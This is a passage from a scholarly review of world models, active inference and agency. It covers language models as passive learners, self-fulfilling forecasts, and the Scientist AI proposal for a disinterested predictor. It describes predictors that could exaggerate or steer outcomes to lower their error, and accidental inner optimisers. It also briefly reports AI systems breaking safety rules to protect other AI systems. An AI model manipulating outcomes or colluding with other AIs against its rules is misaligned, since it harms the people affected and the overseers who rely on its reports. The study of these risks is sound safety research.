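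All these results start from the premise that a system acts or decides well and conclude that it has a model. The agency reading needs the converse, that a system with a model acts or decides well. A Kalman filter is a counterexample because it has a model but only estimates states.

Suppose a ground station tracks a satellite whose engine has failed. Radar measures the satellite's position on a fixed schedule, and a filter combines each measurement with the laws of orbital motion. The filter can predict where the satellite will be in an hour and how uncertain that prediction is. Its designers could also include the engine's effects, so that it could calculate what a burn would have done. This is an adequate model by any ordinary standard. But the filter cannot steer the satellite or choose when to measure it. It does not select its outputs for their effects on the world, so it is not an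 agent.

A defender could reply that, under Virgo and colleagues' definition, the filter does regulate something. An observer could choose as the good set all the states in which the estimate is within a kilometre of the satellite's true position. Without random noise, a filter whose estimate stayed that close would be a good regulator, with beliefs and a goal. The definition allows this, but the filter meets the goal by changing its estimate, and the satellite's path is the same as it would be without a filter. If that is enough for agency, the filter is an agent only in a sense that also covers the doorstop.

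Richens and Everitt prove one result that starts from a model. Given the true causal model, one can calculate the best decision for any objective that depends on its variables. This does not support the agency reading, because the objective is separate from the model of the world, as it is with expected free energy, and someone or something still has to carry out the decision.

Richens and colleagues also distinguish world models from agents. They mention AI safety proposals for "passive oracles", which they describe as essentially world models without agents, and note that a system could learn a world model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites their theorem as proof that general agents need world models, then explores both building the agent and the world model separately and combining them, either of which is compatible with the theorem.

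### What observation leaves open

The best way to repair the agency reading is to require more of an "adequate" model. Perhaps the model must predict what would happen if someone intervened, and perhaps only a system that acts can learn to predict that. The first claim is reasonable, and a small example shows that observation alone is sometimes not enough to make such predictions.

A building's records show, for each evening, whether a window was shut and whether a heater was on. Each was true half the time, and the two agreed 80% of the time:

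| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Window shut | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Window open | 0.1 | 0.4 |

One explanation is that the window controls the heater. People shut the window on half the evenings, and an unreliable switch in the frame then turns the heater on if the window is shut and off if it is open, working correctly 80% of the time. Another is that the heater influences the window. The heater runs on half the evenings, and 80% of the time people shut the window if the heater is on and open it if the heater is off. Both explanations predict exactly the figures in the table, so more records of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

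They disagree about what would happen if someone shut the window regardless of the heater. In the usual notation, do(shut) means that someone sets the window to shut:

- If the window controls the heater, P(on | do(shut)) = 0.8.
- If the heater influences the window, P(on | do(shut)) = 0.5.

In the second case, shutting the window breaks its connection with the heater, which still runs on half the evenings. A system that knew only the table could predict the heater from the window well on ordinary evenings, but it would not know which answer was right.

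The missing information must come from an intervention or from further assumptions. Suppose a visitor shuts the window on ten evenings chosen at random, and the heater is on for eight of them. That result is about seven times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. As with the heater of unknown power, a system can learn this from someone else's record, as long as it knows the visitor's choices did not depend on whether the heater was on.

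The change does not have to be deliberate. Suppose a fault leaves the heater on every evening. The window will now be shut on 80% of evenings instead of 50% if the heater influences the window, but the figure will stay at 50% if the window controls the heater. A system that knew about the fault could therefore tell which one affects the other by watching only the window. Richens and Everitt likewise note that data from a changed environment can in principle reveal the direction of a causal relation even when the learner sees only one of the two variables.

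Richens and Everitt note that ordinary data can reveal the direction of causation if we assume some restrictions on how causes work. Preferring simple mechanisms would not help, because the two explanations are equally simple, but timing might help. If the records showed that the heater always came on a minute after the window shut, and causes come before their effects, the heater could not be the cause. Something else could still be causing both, so the system would have to rule that out too. The satellite filter relies on assumptions of this sort, since its designers put in the laws of motion and it never tested them.

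The repair also sets a standard that some very capable agents would not meet. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal at every goal in its environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It can plan from the probabilities of what follows each of its actions, and these are usually compatible with either causal direction. So if an adequate model must include the direction of every causal relation, an agent can act optimally without an adequate model.

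Acting gives a learner one advantage, since a system that can shut the window can run the test it needs, while a passive one has to wait until someone else runs it or something breaks. This supports a weaker form of the data reading, the view that some causal knowledge depends on interventions unless the learner can make further assumptions. It does not support the agency reading, because a system that reads the visitor's results can learn what shutting the window does without being able to shut it.

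## Generative AI as passive inference, 2023 to 2026

A *large language model* is a program that learns to predict text. In the first stage of its training, called *pretraining*, developers adjust its internal settings, or *weights*, so that it gives a higher probability to each next word in an enormous collection of documents. This lowers the average surprisal of those words. The documents exist before training starts and the model's predictions cannot change them, so pretraining is passive inference.

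Every animal acts while it learns, so language models, which learn without acting, provide a test that animals cannot. Several leading proponents of active inference have argued that this limits what the models can understand.

### The argument from passive learning

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) compares systems that generate text or images with brains, which, according to active inference, also use generative models. An animal's model has to control the interactions that keep the animal alive, so it must capture how the animal's actions affect its senses. The animal also tests the model constantly by acting on its predictions and finding out whether they were right. A generative AI system learns its model from data without controlling such interactions or testing its predictions through action. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that intervening in the world is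 "essential to the development of genuine understanding".

This argument combines claims about meaning, causal knowledge and agency, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that words get their meaning from experience. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, give the example of a robot asked to pass a fragile cup. People handle breakable things before they learn the word "fragile", whereas a robot built on a language model starts with the word. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, add that organisms sense their own internal states and so learn what is good or bad for them.

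A language model has never dropped a cup and has nothing to lose if one breaks, but these are separate deficiencies. A robot that pushed cups off tables all day would learn from its own actions how they break, yet it still might not matter to the robot whether they did. A more active way of learning will therefore not supply understanding if understanding requires that something be at stake. It may also be unnecessary if understanding requires only correct expectations about cups, since a model might get those from reading.

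Di Paolo, White and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Active inference goes to school*, although Andy Clark co-wrote both that paper and *Generating meaning*. They also describe language models as passive learners whose knowledge of the world comes second-hand from human experience. They doubt that the models of the time had true understanding, but say nobody can rule out that disembodied systems will achieve it in some sense.

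Understanding the world can also conflict with being able to act in it. Pezzulo and colleagues wrote in their paper on the simulated finger that organisms use generative models to get around adaptively, not only to understand. *Shared worlds, shared minds* similarly says that the brain does not necessarily need a high-fidelity map. The simulated bacteria that learned while pursuing a goal ended up with less accurate models than those that acted at random. So if "understanding" means having an accurate and general model, learning through purposeful action may sometimes produce less understanding.

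### What a reader can learn about causes

The claim about causal knowledge depends on what "passive" means. *Grounded world models* calls training passive when someone other than the learner selects the data. Such data can still describe many interventions. People write up clinical trials, publish recipes, and complain online about what happened after they pressed a button. A model trained on these accounts is like the system in the earlier example that learned what shutting the window does by reading the visitor's results.

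Readers do have a disadvantage, because other people decide what to write down. Suppose a repair works half the time, and people report every success but only one failure in five. After 100 attempts, there would be 50 reports of success and 10 of failure, and a reader would conclude that the repair works 83% of the time. Someone who tried the repair repeatedly would discover the true rate. A reader could correct the estimate if it knew how often people report failures, but it would have to learn that from somewhere too.

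*Shared worlds, shared minds* goes further, arguing that training only on human data may impose a ceiling because a system that cannot experiment cannot go beyond its training data or discover anything new. This is too strong. A system that only reads can combine two reports that no person has read together and reach a conclusion found in neither. But somebody has to do an experiment to learn facts that the system cannot infer from its reading, such as the strength of a new material unlike any that people have described.

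The paper also raises the opposite possibility, that "agency may be unnecessary" if the data is large and varied enough, because it would then contain every relevant contingency and systems might form good internal representations regardless of how they got the data. This is a substantial concession to critics of the data reading. The disagreement is then about how much data is enough and whether anyone could collect it.

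### Learning passively and acting later

*Shared worlds, shared minds* says that current models cannot choose what to read or direct their own learning, and that they "have no intentions". The first claim is about training, and the second is about the trained system. A system that learned passively may still act afterwards. Hu's driving system, for example, learned from recordings of an expert and then steered a simulated car. How a system obtained its model does not determine whether it later selects outputs for their effects.

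The argument from passive learning also counts against the agency reading. The argument's proponents accept that language models are generative models but deny that they are agents, so in their view a generative model is not enough for agency. They could reply that a passively learned model is not an *adequate* one, but they would then need to say what it fails to predict, and a list of such failures may soon be out of date.

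*Shared worlds, shared minds* considers three ways developers could build robots and other embodied systems. They could continue to train them on human data, which is the easiest to engineer. They could let the systems learn by acting on their physical surroundings, which would supply virtually endless data but would be slow, expensive and harder for people to oversee. Or they could have the systems learn alongside people, as children do. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston suggest that systems that learn this way might share human norms from the start, but they acknowledge that the approach is largely untried.

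*Grounded world models*, from July 2026, describes brain systems that support the case for learning by acting. In mammals, for example, *grid cells* fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, which helps it track its position. The animal's movements calibrate this system. Yet grid cell activity can appear before an animal has any experience of navigation, which suggests that much of the system's structure is already in place. The paper contrasts this with AI systems, which start with no such structure. It also means that an animal does not acquire its whole model by acting. Evolution supplied part of it, and although the animal's ancestors had to act to survive, the animal did not gather the evidence behind that part itself.

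The 2026 paper reaches a more tentative conclusion than *Generating meaning*. It leaves open whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and says that active and passive learning may converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space.

### Outputs as actions

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, replied to *Generating meaning*, which circulated before its publication in 2024. They argue that language models already act, and that the difference between these models and organisms is "mostly a matter of degree". A model has no muscles, but its outputs affect the world when people publish its text on the web, carry out plans it suggests, feed its answers into other software, or pick up ideas from it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat the outputs as the active states of a Markov blanket and the texts in the training data as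 its sensory states. Some of those texts may eventually reflect the effects of earlier outputs.

In their view, what language models lacked in 2023 was a fast loop from action back to learning. An animal sees the result of a movement almost at once. Developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and the effects of the old model's outputs mostly did not reach the new one's training. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap, because a model that adapts quickly and works independently is worth more money. They describe several ways it could happen:

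- Text written by one model ends up on the internet and in the training data of the next.
- Developers use conversations with users to adjust later versions of the same model.
- The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

With each item, the feedback gets faster and makes up more of the training data. Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models would have to be similar enough to identify with one another, since otherwise the system that acted would not be the one that learned from the result.

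They expected a tighter loop to increase a model's knowledge of itself. A person whose only sensory input came from dozens of security cameras could find herself on the screens by waving a hand and seeing which figure waved. She could also find herself if someone told her what colour her hair was, so the example shows that acting makes the information easy to get, but not that it is the only way to get it.

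Their main forecast was that closing the loop would make language models more agentic. Reducing prediction error would be enough for the models to learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if developers did not try to make them do so.

#### Does influence amount to action?

Kulveit and colleagues are right that a language model's outputs have effects. A traffic forecast also has effects, since predicting a jam on a road can empty it. But to be an agent under the definition used here, a system must select its outputs *for* their effects, and a system could have a great deal of influence without doing so.

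The forecast faces a similar difficulty. The action rule in active inference includes the factor ∂o/∂a, the effect of action on observation. During pretraining this factor is zero because the text is fixed. If the model's outputs later influence the text it learns from, the factor becomes nonzero over the full cycle of release and retraining. But ordinary pretraining only adjusts the weights to fit the text and does not calculate how earlier outputs changed it. A model's predictions could improve if its outputs made future data easier to predict, but only some training arrangements would reinforce this, so a closed loop makes the forecast possible but not inevitable.

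### Language models that act during training

Both sides were arguing about the models available at the time, and developers have since changed how they build them. *Grounded world models* notes that a more interactive, usually much shorter stage can follow pretraining. For leading language models, this stage includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and developers adjust its weights to make successful outputs more likely. Many of these models also use tools such as web browsers and programming environments, so they receive the results of their actions and can change what they do next.

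| Stage | Can outputs change what the model observes? | Do the weights change? | What the changes favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | Yes | Accurate predictions of existing text |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Yes | Yes | Outputs that earn reward |
| Ordinary use with tools | Yes | Usually not | – |

Kulveit and colleagues correctly expected developers to work on closing the loop they described, which is now partly closed. Their more distinctive prediction, about a drive that arises from prediction error alone, is harder to check because reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks. If a system trained this way sets out to change something in the world, the reward is enough to explain it. To test the prediction, researchers would need a system that is trained only to predict accurately and whose outputs influence its later training data.

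#### How long a task can an agent finish?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, defines a model's *50% time horizon* as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and at more than five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

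*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an earlier METR paper, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with improved reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is a clear case of using feedback from action. A model that misremembers the name of a command will give a wrong answer if it can only write one, but if it can run the command, it gets an error message, looks up the correct name and carries on. Success in the second case reflects the combination of model and tools more than what the model learned from reading.

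#### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of simple video games that test more directly whether a system can learn by acting. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment. The foundation scores systems by how few actions they need compared with people, which penalises a system that tries everything. It does not count internal reasoning steps as actions.

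Human testers could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The low scores were poor evidence that passive learning fails, and so gave little support to *Generating meaning*, because the leading systems of that time had already learned from the results of their own outputs.

Success at such games also does not show what a purely passive model can do. A system that was trained with reinforcement learning and chooses its own experiments during the test may succeed because of that training or those experiments, rather than what it learned from reading.

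In ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's older set of puzzles, the player sees a few examples of a pattern and has to apply it to a new grid. Language models that reason at length before answering do much better on these puzzles than models that don't, which still do poorly. This difference is not due to exploration, because every puzzle presents all its evidence at the start. Additional training may explain part of it. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's code for colours without being told it, which suggests that its training data included similar puzzles.

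A yoked comparison would be more informative and should be much easier to run with AI systems than with living neurons. Researchers could record all of one system's actions and observations while it learned a game, then give the recording to a model that had only been through pretraining. They could then test how well both predict the result of each possible move. If the passive model did worse, the difference might come from the player's reinforcement learning, so researchers would also need to give the recording to a copy of the player that had not chosen the moves.

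### An attempt to measure agency

As more companies call their systems agents, it becomes useful to know how much agency a system has. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, propose a way to measure it in *Active Inference* (April 2026). Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, they say that an agent's actions must be intentional, rational and explainable. An action is intentional if it comes from the agent's own beliefs and desires, rational if it follows from the agent's understanding of the world, and explainable if an observer can trace it to those internal states. They argue that active inference models meet all three conditions because the models store beliefs and preferences separately and choose actions by expected free energy.

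The rationality condition is less demanding than it sounds. Wilson and colleagues write that rationality is "guaranteed given the agent's generative model", so they attribute any strange behaviour to wrong beliefs or unusual preferences. No behaviour could then show that an active inference agent was irrational. The explainability condition, however, can be too demanding, because it depends partly on the observer. A language model might fail it only because nobody yet knows how to read its internal states.

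What Wilson and colleagues actually calculate is *empowerment*, the quantity that guided one of the planners in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation:

Empowerment = max over P(a) of I(A; O)

Here, I is mutual information, A is the action, O is the next observation, and P(a) is the probability of choosing action a. If an agent has four actions and each leads to a different observation, its empowerment is 2 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, its empowerment is zero.

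They calculate this for a simulated agent in a small maze. One side has cheese and the other has an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it is trapped there and keeps observing the same thing whatever it does.

| Situation | Distinguishable options | Empowerment |
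|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |
| In the trap | 1 | 0 bits |

At the start, left and right count as one option because each is equally likely to lead to cheese or a shock. After the cue, the agent knows which side leads to cheese and which to a shock, so all three actions have different predicted results. Wilson and colleagues call the three levels of agency intermediate, high and low. They conclude that exploration increases empowerment, so a designer who builds an agent to minimise free energy does not need to add empowerment as a separate goal.

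The calculation is correct for this maze, but it measures the agent's options, not how it chooses among them. The formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing, so an agent that picked its next move at random after visiting the cue would also score 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues consider a version that includes preferences, but an agent that loves cheese always scores zero there because its preference leaves it only one move. They acknowledge this and use the version that ignores preferences.

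The score also depends on how the modeller describes the observations. In a standard version of the maze from a software package, the agent also observes its own position, which makes 24 possible observations. Each action leads to a different set of them, so empowerment starts at its maximum and visiting the cue cannot raise it. Wilson and colleagues point this out themselves and suggest counting only the observations the agent has preferences about.

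Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the true workings of the maze, so the trapped agent predicts its next observation perfectly but has zero empowerment. By this measure, too, a system can have an accurate model and no agency.

Wilson and colleagues also conclude that systems with no empowerment respond only to external constraints such as physical barriers, while highly empowered ones have to be governed by influencing their preferences. Their simulation does not test any method of control. Applying the rule to the simulation also gives an odd result, because an agent that visits the cue and then takes the cheese goes from intermediate to high to zero agency in two moves, and would need a different kind of governance after each one.

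Wilson and colleagues did not apply the measure to a language model. In the maze, they could read the agent's predictions from a table they had written. For a language model that uses tools, researchers would first have to find out what the model predicts each possible action would do, then decide which differences between the predicted results should count.

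## When a predictor can lower its error by changing the world, 2019 to 2026

A forecast can influence the event it predicts. If people hear that a bank is likely to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Kulveit and colleagues expected language models to learn to exploit such effects. Whether a predictor would do so depends on whether its training or its rule for choosing outputs responds to them.

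In active inference, the rule for action follows the gradient of prediction error with respect to action, which includes the action's effect on the world. Training on a fixed dataset involves no such effect, because a model's predictions cannot change data already recorded, such as the rainfall in 1950.

### The forecaster and the bank run

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, in which its customers rush to withdraw their money. The customers hear the forecast, and a run then happens with probability q = 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecaster's error is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there is not. On average this is

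q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

The same quantity equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term measures how unpredictable runs are, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability.

| Forecast | Probability of a run | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

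A forecaster who covers many similar banks could retrain on past outcomes. If the first forecast is 0.3, 45% of the banks have runs, so the next forecast is 0.45. The one after that is 0.525, and further retraining moves the forecast towards 0.6. At 0.6 the forecast is accurate and retraining no longer changes it.

A forecaster who takes the influence into account would announce 1 instead. Runs then happen 80% of the time, so the forecast is wrong, but the error is lower because runs have become easier to predict. The slope of the error shows where the two forecasters part:

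slope = 2(p − q) + 0.5(1 − 2p)

The first term treats the probability of a run as fixed. The second comes from the forecast's effect on customers and corresponds to the path through the world in active inference. Retraining uses only the first term, which is zero at 0.6. The two terms add up to −0.1 at every forecast, so a forecaster who follows the full slope keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 1.

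If the forecaster is a program that chooses p by predicting how customers will react, it selects its output for the effect on the world. This makes it an agent in the sense used here, although its designers asked only for low error. A program could also arrive at 1 by trial and error. Training would then have selected that output because of its effects, but the finished program may announce 1 every time without predicting anything about customers.

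Minimising average surprisal creates the same problem as minimising squared error. The best forecast is then about 0.82, which produces runs 71% of the time and lowers average surprisal from 0.673 to 0.638. Both measures are *strictly proper scoring rules*, meaning that only the honest forecast scores best when forecasts don't affect the outcome. But for any such rule, some pattern of influence makes a dishonest forecast score best.

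### From a parable to performative prediction

Abram Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine built to make accurate forecasts. One worry in the story is that the machine could make stocks rise by predicting that they will. Demski connected the story to *oracle AI*, systems that only answer questions, and to *inner optimisers*, goal-seeking processes that might develop inside a trained system.

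The story also raises the possibility that a forecaster who competes with others might gain by making the world less predictable. For example, an executive can profit by betting against his own company's shares and then ruining the company, because nobody else expected it to fail.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, gives a general mathematical treatment of models whose use changes the distribution of the data they have to predict. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data its use produces, no other model would have lower error. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. In the bank example, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal. When predictions don't influence the data, the two definitions are equivalent.

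The optimal model's error can never be higher than a stable model's, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes in its work on detecting such influence in data streams. This follows from the definitions, because the search for the optimum includes the stable models. The optimal model can still be inaccurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that it may not be the best model even for the data it produces. If 80% of banks have runs after a forecast of 1, then 0.8 would be a better forecast for that data, but announcing 0.8 would cut the rate to 70%.

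The survey also gives conditions under which repeated retraining finds a stable model. Broadly, the error must curve steeply enough around its minimum, and the data must not change too much when the model changes. The bank example meets these conditions, because each round of retraining halves the distance to 0.6. Forecasts of whether a beach will be crowded might not meet them. If a forecast of p keeps people away, so that the beach is crowded with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.2 leads to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and retraining never reaches the accurate forecast of 0.5.

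Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, observed that stable models can be far from optimal and developed algorithms to lower the performative error directly. This may suit a decision-maker when the error measures a real cost, such as a lender's losses. But using the same approach to estimate the likelihood of a bank run would give a less accurate answer and cause more runs.

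An accurate forecast can also cause harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that actively shape outcomes but whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from what happens, and discusses whether such predictors are valuable. Suppose customers stay calm if the forecast probability of a bank run is below one half, so that 10% of banks have runs, but panic if it is higher, so that 90% do. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate and have the same expected error, but the 0.9 forecast causes nine times as many runs.

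### Training schemes that reward influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied when a learner that can influence its own data starts to do so. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. For example, a recommendation system might predict clicks better by learning what its users like, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The incentive to change the users is *hidden* if the system behaves as though it did not exist. Krueger and his colleagues warn that a new learning algorithm or training method could reveal the incentive, so that the system starts to act on it.

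Krueger and colleagues built simple tests for this. In one, a learner could take a reward immediately or give it up for a larger one later. The learners counted only immediate rewards, so they should have ignored the later one. But some gave up the immediate reward when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. Population-based training compared results over a longer period, so it favoured learners whose earlier choices had improved their later rewards. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, sometimes gave up the immediate reward even without population-based training. In a simulated recommendation system, strong versions of population-based training improved performance partly by changing the users.

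An outer process can do this in the bank example. Suppose ten forecasters each cover a different region, and some habitually exaggerate. A forecaster who announces 0.7 has an expected error of 0.23, compared with 0.24 for one who announces the accurate 0.6. If an operator keeps copying the forecasters with the lowest errors, exaggeration will spread, even though no forecaster has calculated its effect on customers. Removing the second term from the slope is therefore not enough to prevent exaggeration if people later select models by their performance in use.

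Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from the changes it had made. This helps when the benefit arrives later, but it would not help with the bank forecasts, because each forecaster's score depends on the event its forecast influenced. The experiments used small artificial environments, so they show that particular training schemes can reward influence, but not how often large models exploit it.

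### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build a predictor that has no such incentive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their proposal *Scientist AI*. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with a system that answers questions by working out what those theories imply. They want it to help human scientists and to check actions that other AI systems propose. Bengio launched an organisation called LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

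Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI* that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the ways a system can affect the world. Each comes in degrees, and they want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Contrary to the agency reading, they hold that a system can understand the world to any depth without having a preference about how it turns out.

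The 2025 proposal tries to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or did not affect the rest of the world. Suppose that 30% of banks have runs when nobody publishes a forecast. The system would then answer 0.3 and have no reason to exaggerate. But if someone published that answer, 45% of banks would have runs. The system's expected error would then be 0.27, the highest in the table, because its forecast assumes that nobody publishes it.

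Leaving the system out of its own predictions may not remove the influence either. The system could notice that some unidentified forecaster is nearly always right, try to predict what that forecaster will announce, and give that as its answer. If the system is that forecaster, its answers could become self-fulfilling even though it has no explicit model of itself.

#### Asking what an announcement would do

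Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, handle the problem differently. Their *Predictor*, Q, estimates probabilities and is meant to know that publishing a forecast can have effects. One can ask it how likely a run would be if the system announced a particular value. A separate program, the *scaffold*, then looks for a value that would still be accurate after its release:

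q = Q(run | do(announce q))

In the main bank example, the only solution is 0.6. Before the scaffold announces it, a *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the announcement. If the harm is a run, announcing 0.6 raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.6. Its log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), rise from −0.85 to 0.41, an increase of 1.25. If the designers have set the limit for this increase at 1, the system withholds the forecast.

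There may be several solutions, as with the customers who either stay calm or panic. The scaffold can then use an explicit rule to choose the safer one, 0.1. If there is no solution, it can choose the value that comes closest. Choosing 0.1 *because* it leads to fewer runs is selecting an output for its effect, so the complete system has some agency. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even when its Predictor is not, but they want any agency to be in code that people can inspect rather than in the Predictor's learned weights.

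*AI Safety* (2026) supports this use of the Predictor, for example to estimate the consequences of a software update that another AI system proposes to install. However, it treats the Predictor as one part of a larger safety system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

#### Training without feedback from consequences

Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor's training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in the training objective, the updates to the Predictor or the choice between saved versions may reward it for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Researchers who observe what its forecasts led to can include those observations as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run.

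Training may still involve calculating what would happen after a forecast, but software blocks any signal that would adjust the Predictor because of those effects. This removes the second term in the slope. One proposed design trains the Predictor to explain past records, then uses the explanations to predict the future without letting errors in those predictions alter the explanations. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this design meets the full mathematical version of their condition.

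They also want to change how the Predictor reads text. A program would convert a Flat Earth website's statement that "the Earth is accelerating upwards" into a record that the website made this claim. The Predictor would then estimate separately whether the claim is true. Likewise, it would treat a person's stated goal as something to explain rather than imitate. *AI Safety* suggests that language models' imitation of human drives could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that training assistants to please people teaches the assistants to "care" about the consequences of their outputs.

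In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that making AI honest requires changing only the training objective and the way the data is processed. Those changes are still substantial. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that converts text must achieve, but it does not provide a finished algorithm for that program or test whether a complete Predictor would work as intended.

Repeated training runs would also create a loop between forecasts and data. If every new dataset includes the results of earlier forecasts, the process resembles the retraining that led to 0.6. The Predictor still influences runs, but training does not pressure it to exploit that influence. Developers would restore that pressure if they chose between versions by their record in use, because the version that always announced 1 would have a lower error. Bengio and colleagues forbid such selection, but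 a company that followed their rule would sometimes have to keep the version with the worse record.

#### Steering with accurate forecasts

The problem is harder when many forecasts would each be accurate. Bengio and colleagues imagine a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, that becomes the true probability.

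A Predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of position 10 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, but the marker would tend to end up near 10. Minimising error would favour probabilities of 1/4 or 3/4, where the expected squared error is 0.19, over 1/2, where it is 0.25. But it gives no reason to prefer one direction to the other, so a preference for position 10 would have to come from elsewhere.

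Consequence-invariance is meant to exclude such preferences. Formally, it requires the Predictor to treat two sets of possible futures alike if they are interchangeable given the past and the system's initial assumptions. In the example, left and right are interchangeable when the marker starts at 0, so a Predictor that favours moving right at position 5 must favour moving left equally strongly at −5. A Predictor that steers towards 10 breaks this rule because it favours moving right at both positions.

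Bengio and colleagues point out that the rule would still allow steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and that the rule's strength depends on how many such symmetries the Predictor's questions can express. This could seriously limit the rule outside simple examples. A bank run and a calm month are not mirror images, so it is much less clear what treating them alike would mean. A partly trained Predictor will also usually break the rule by making uneven errors, so Bengio and colleagues apply the rule to the training process instead.

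### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

A training process can fail to reward influence and still produce a Predictor that seeks it. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that an inner optimiser might develop by accident and give answers that lead to serious harm. Their main theorem limits the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

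They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and to cause severe harm it would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That number is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. But the argument for a small R is much weaker if they are not. A Predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might misjudge thousands of replies for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors made that error, close to 1% could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but expect it to be rare.

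They also say that researchers cannot directly calculate R or C in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training errors. Finding many would disprove a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The theorem is therefore useful for stating what the safety argument depends on, but it does not yet provide a numerical estimate of the risk.

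Another objection is that the Predictor might not report everything it has learned. Bengio and colleagues try to reduce this problem by having the system list the statements its answer relies on and estimate a probability for each, which would let people inspect its reasoning. They concede that some of what the system has learned might not be expressible in such statements.

### Valuing an experiment without running it

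Scientists have to run experiments, look things up and adapt to what they find. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system could do this with a predictor that never acts, because another part of the system can act. They had argued in their 2025 paper that probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments, so scientific discovery does not require agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The earlier example of the window and the heater shows how this could work. If someone forces the window shut, one explanation of the building's records gives an 80% chance that the heater is on, and the other gives a 50% chance. A predictor can calculate beforehand that forcing the window shut on one evening would provide about 0.07 bits of information about which explanation is right, while watching another ordinary evening would provide none.

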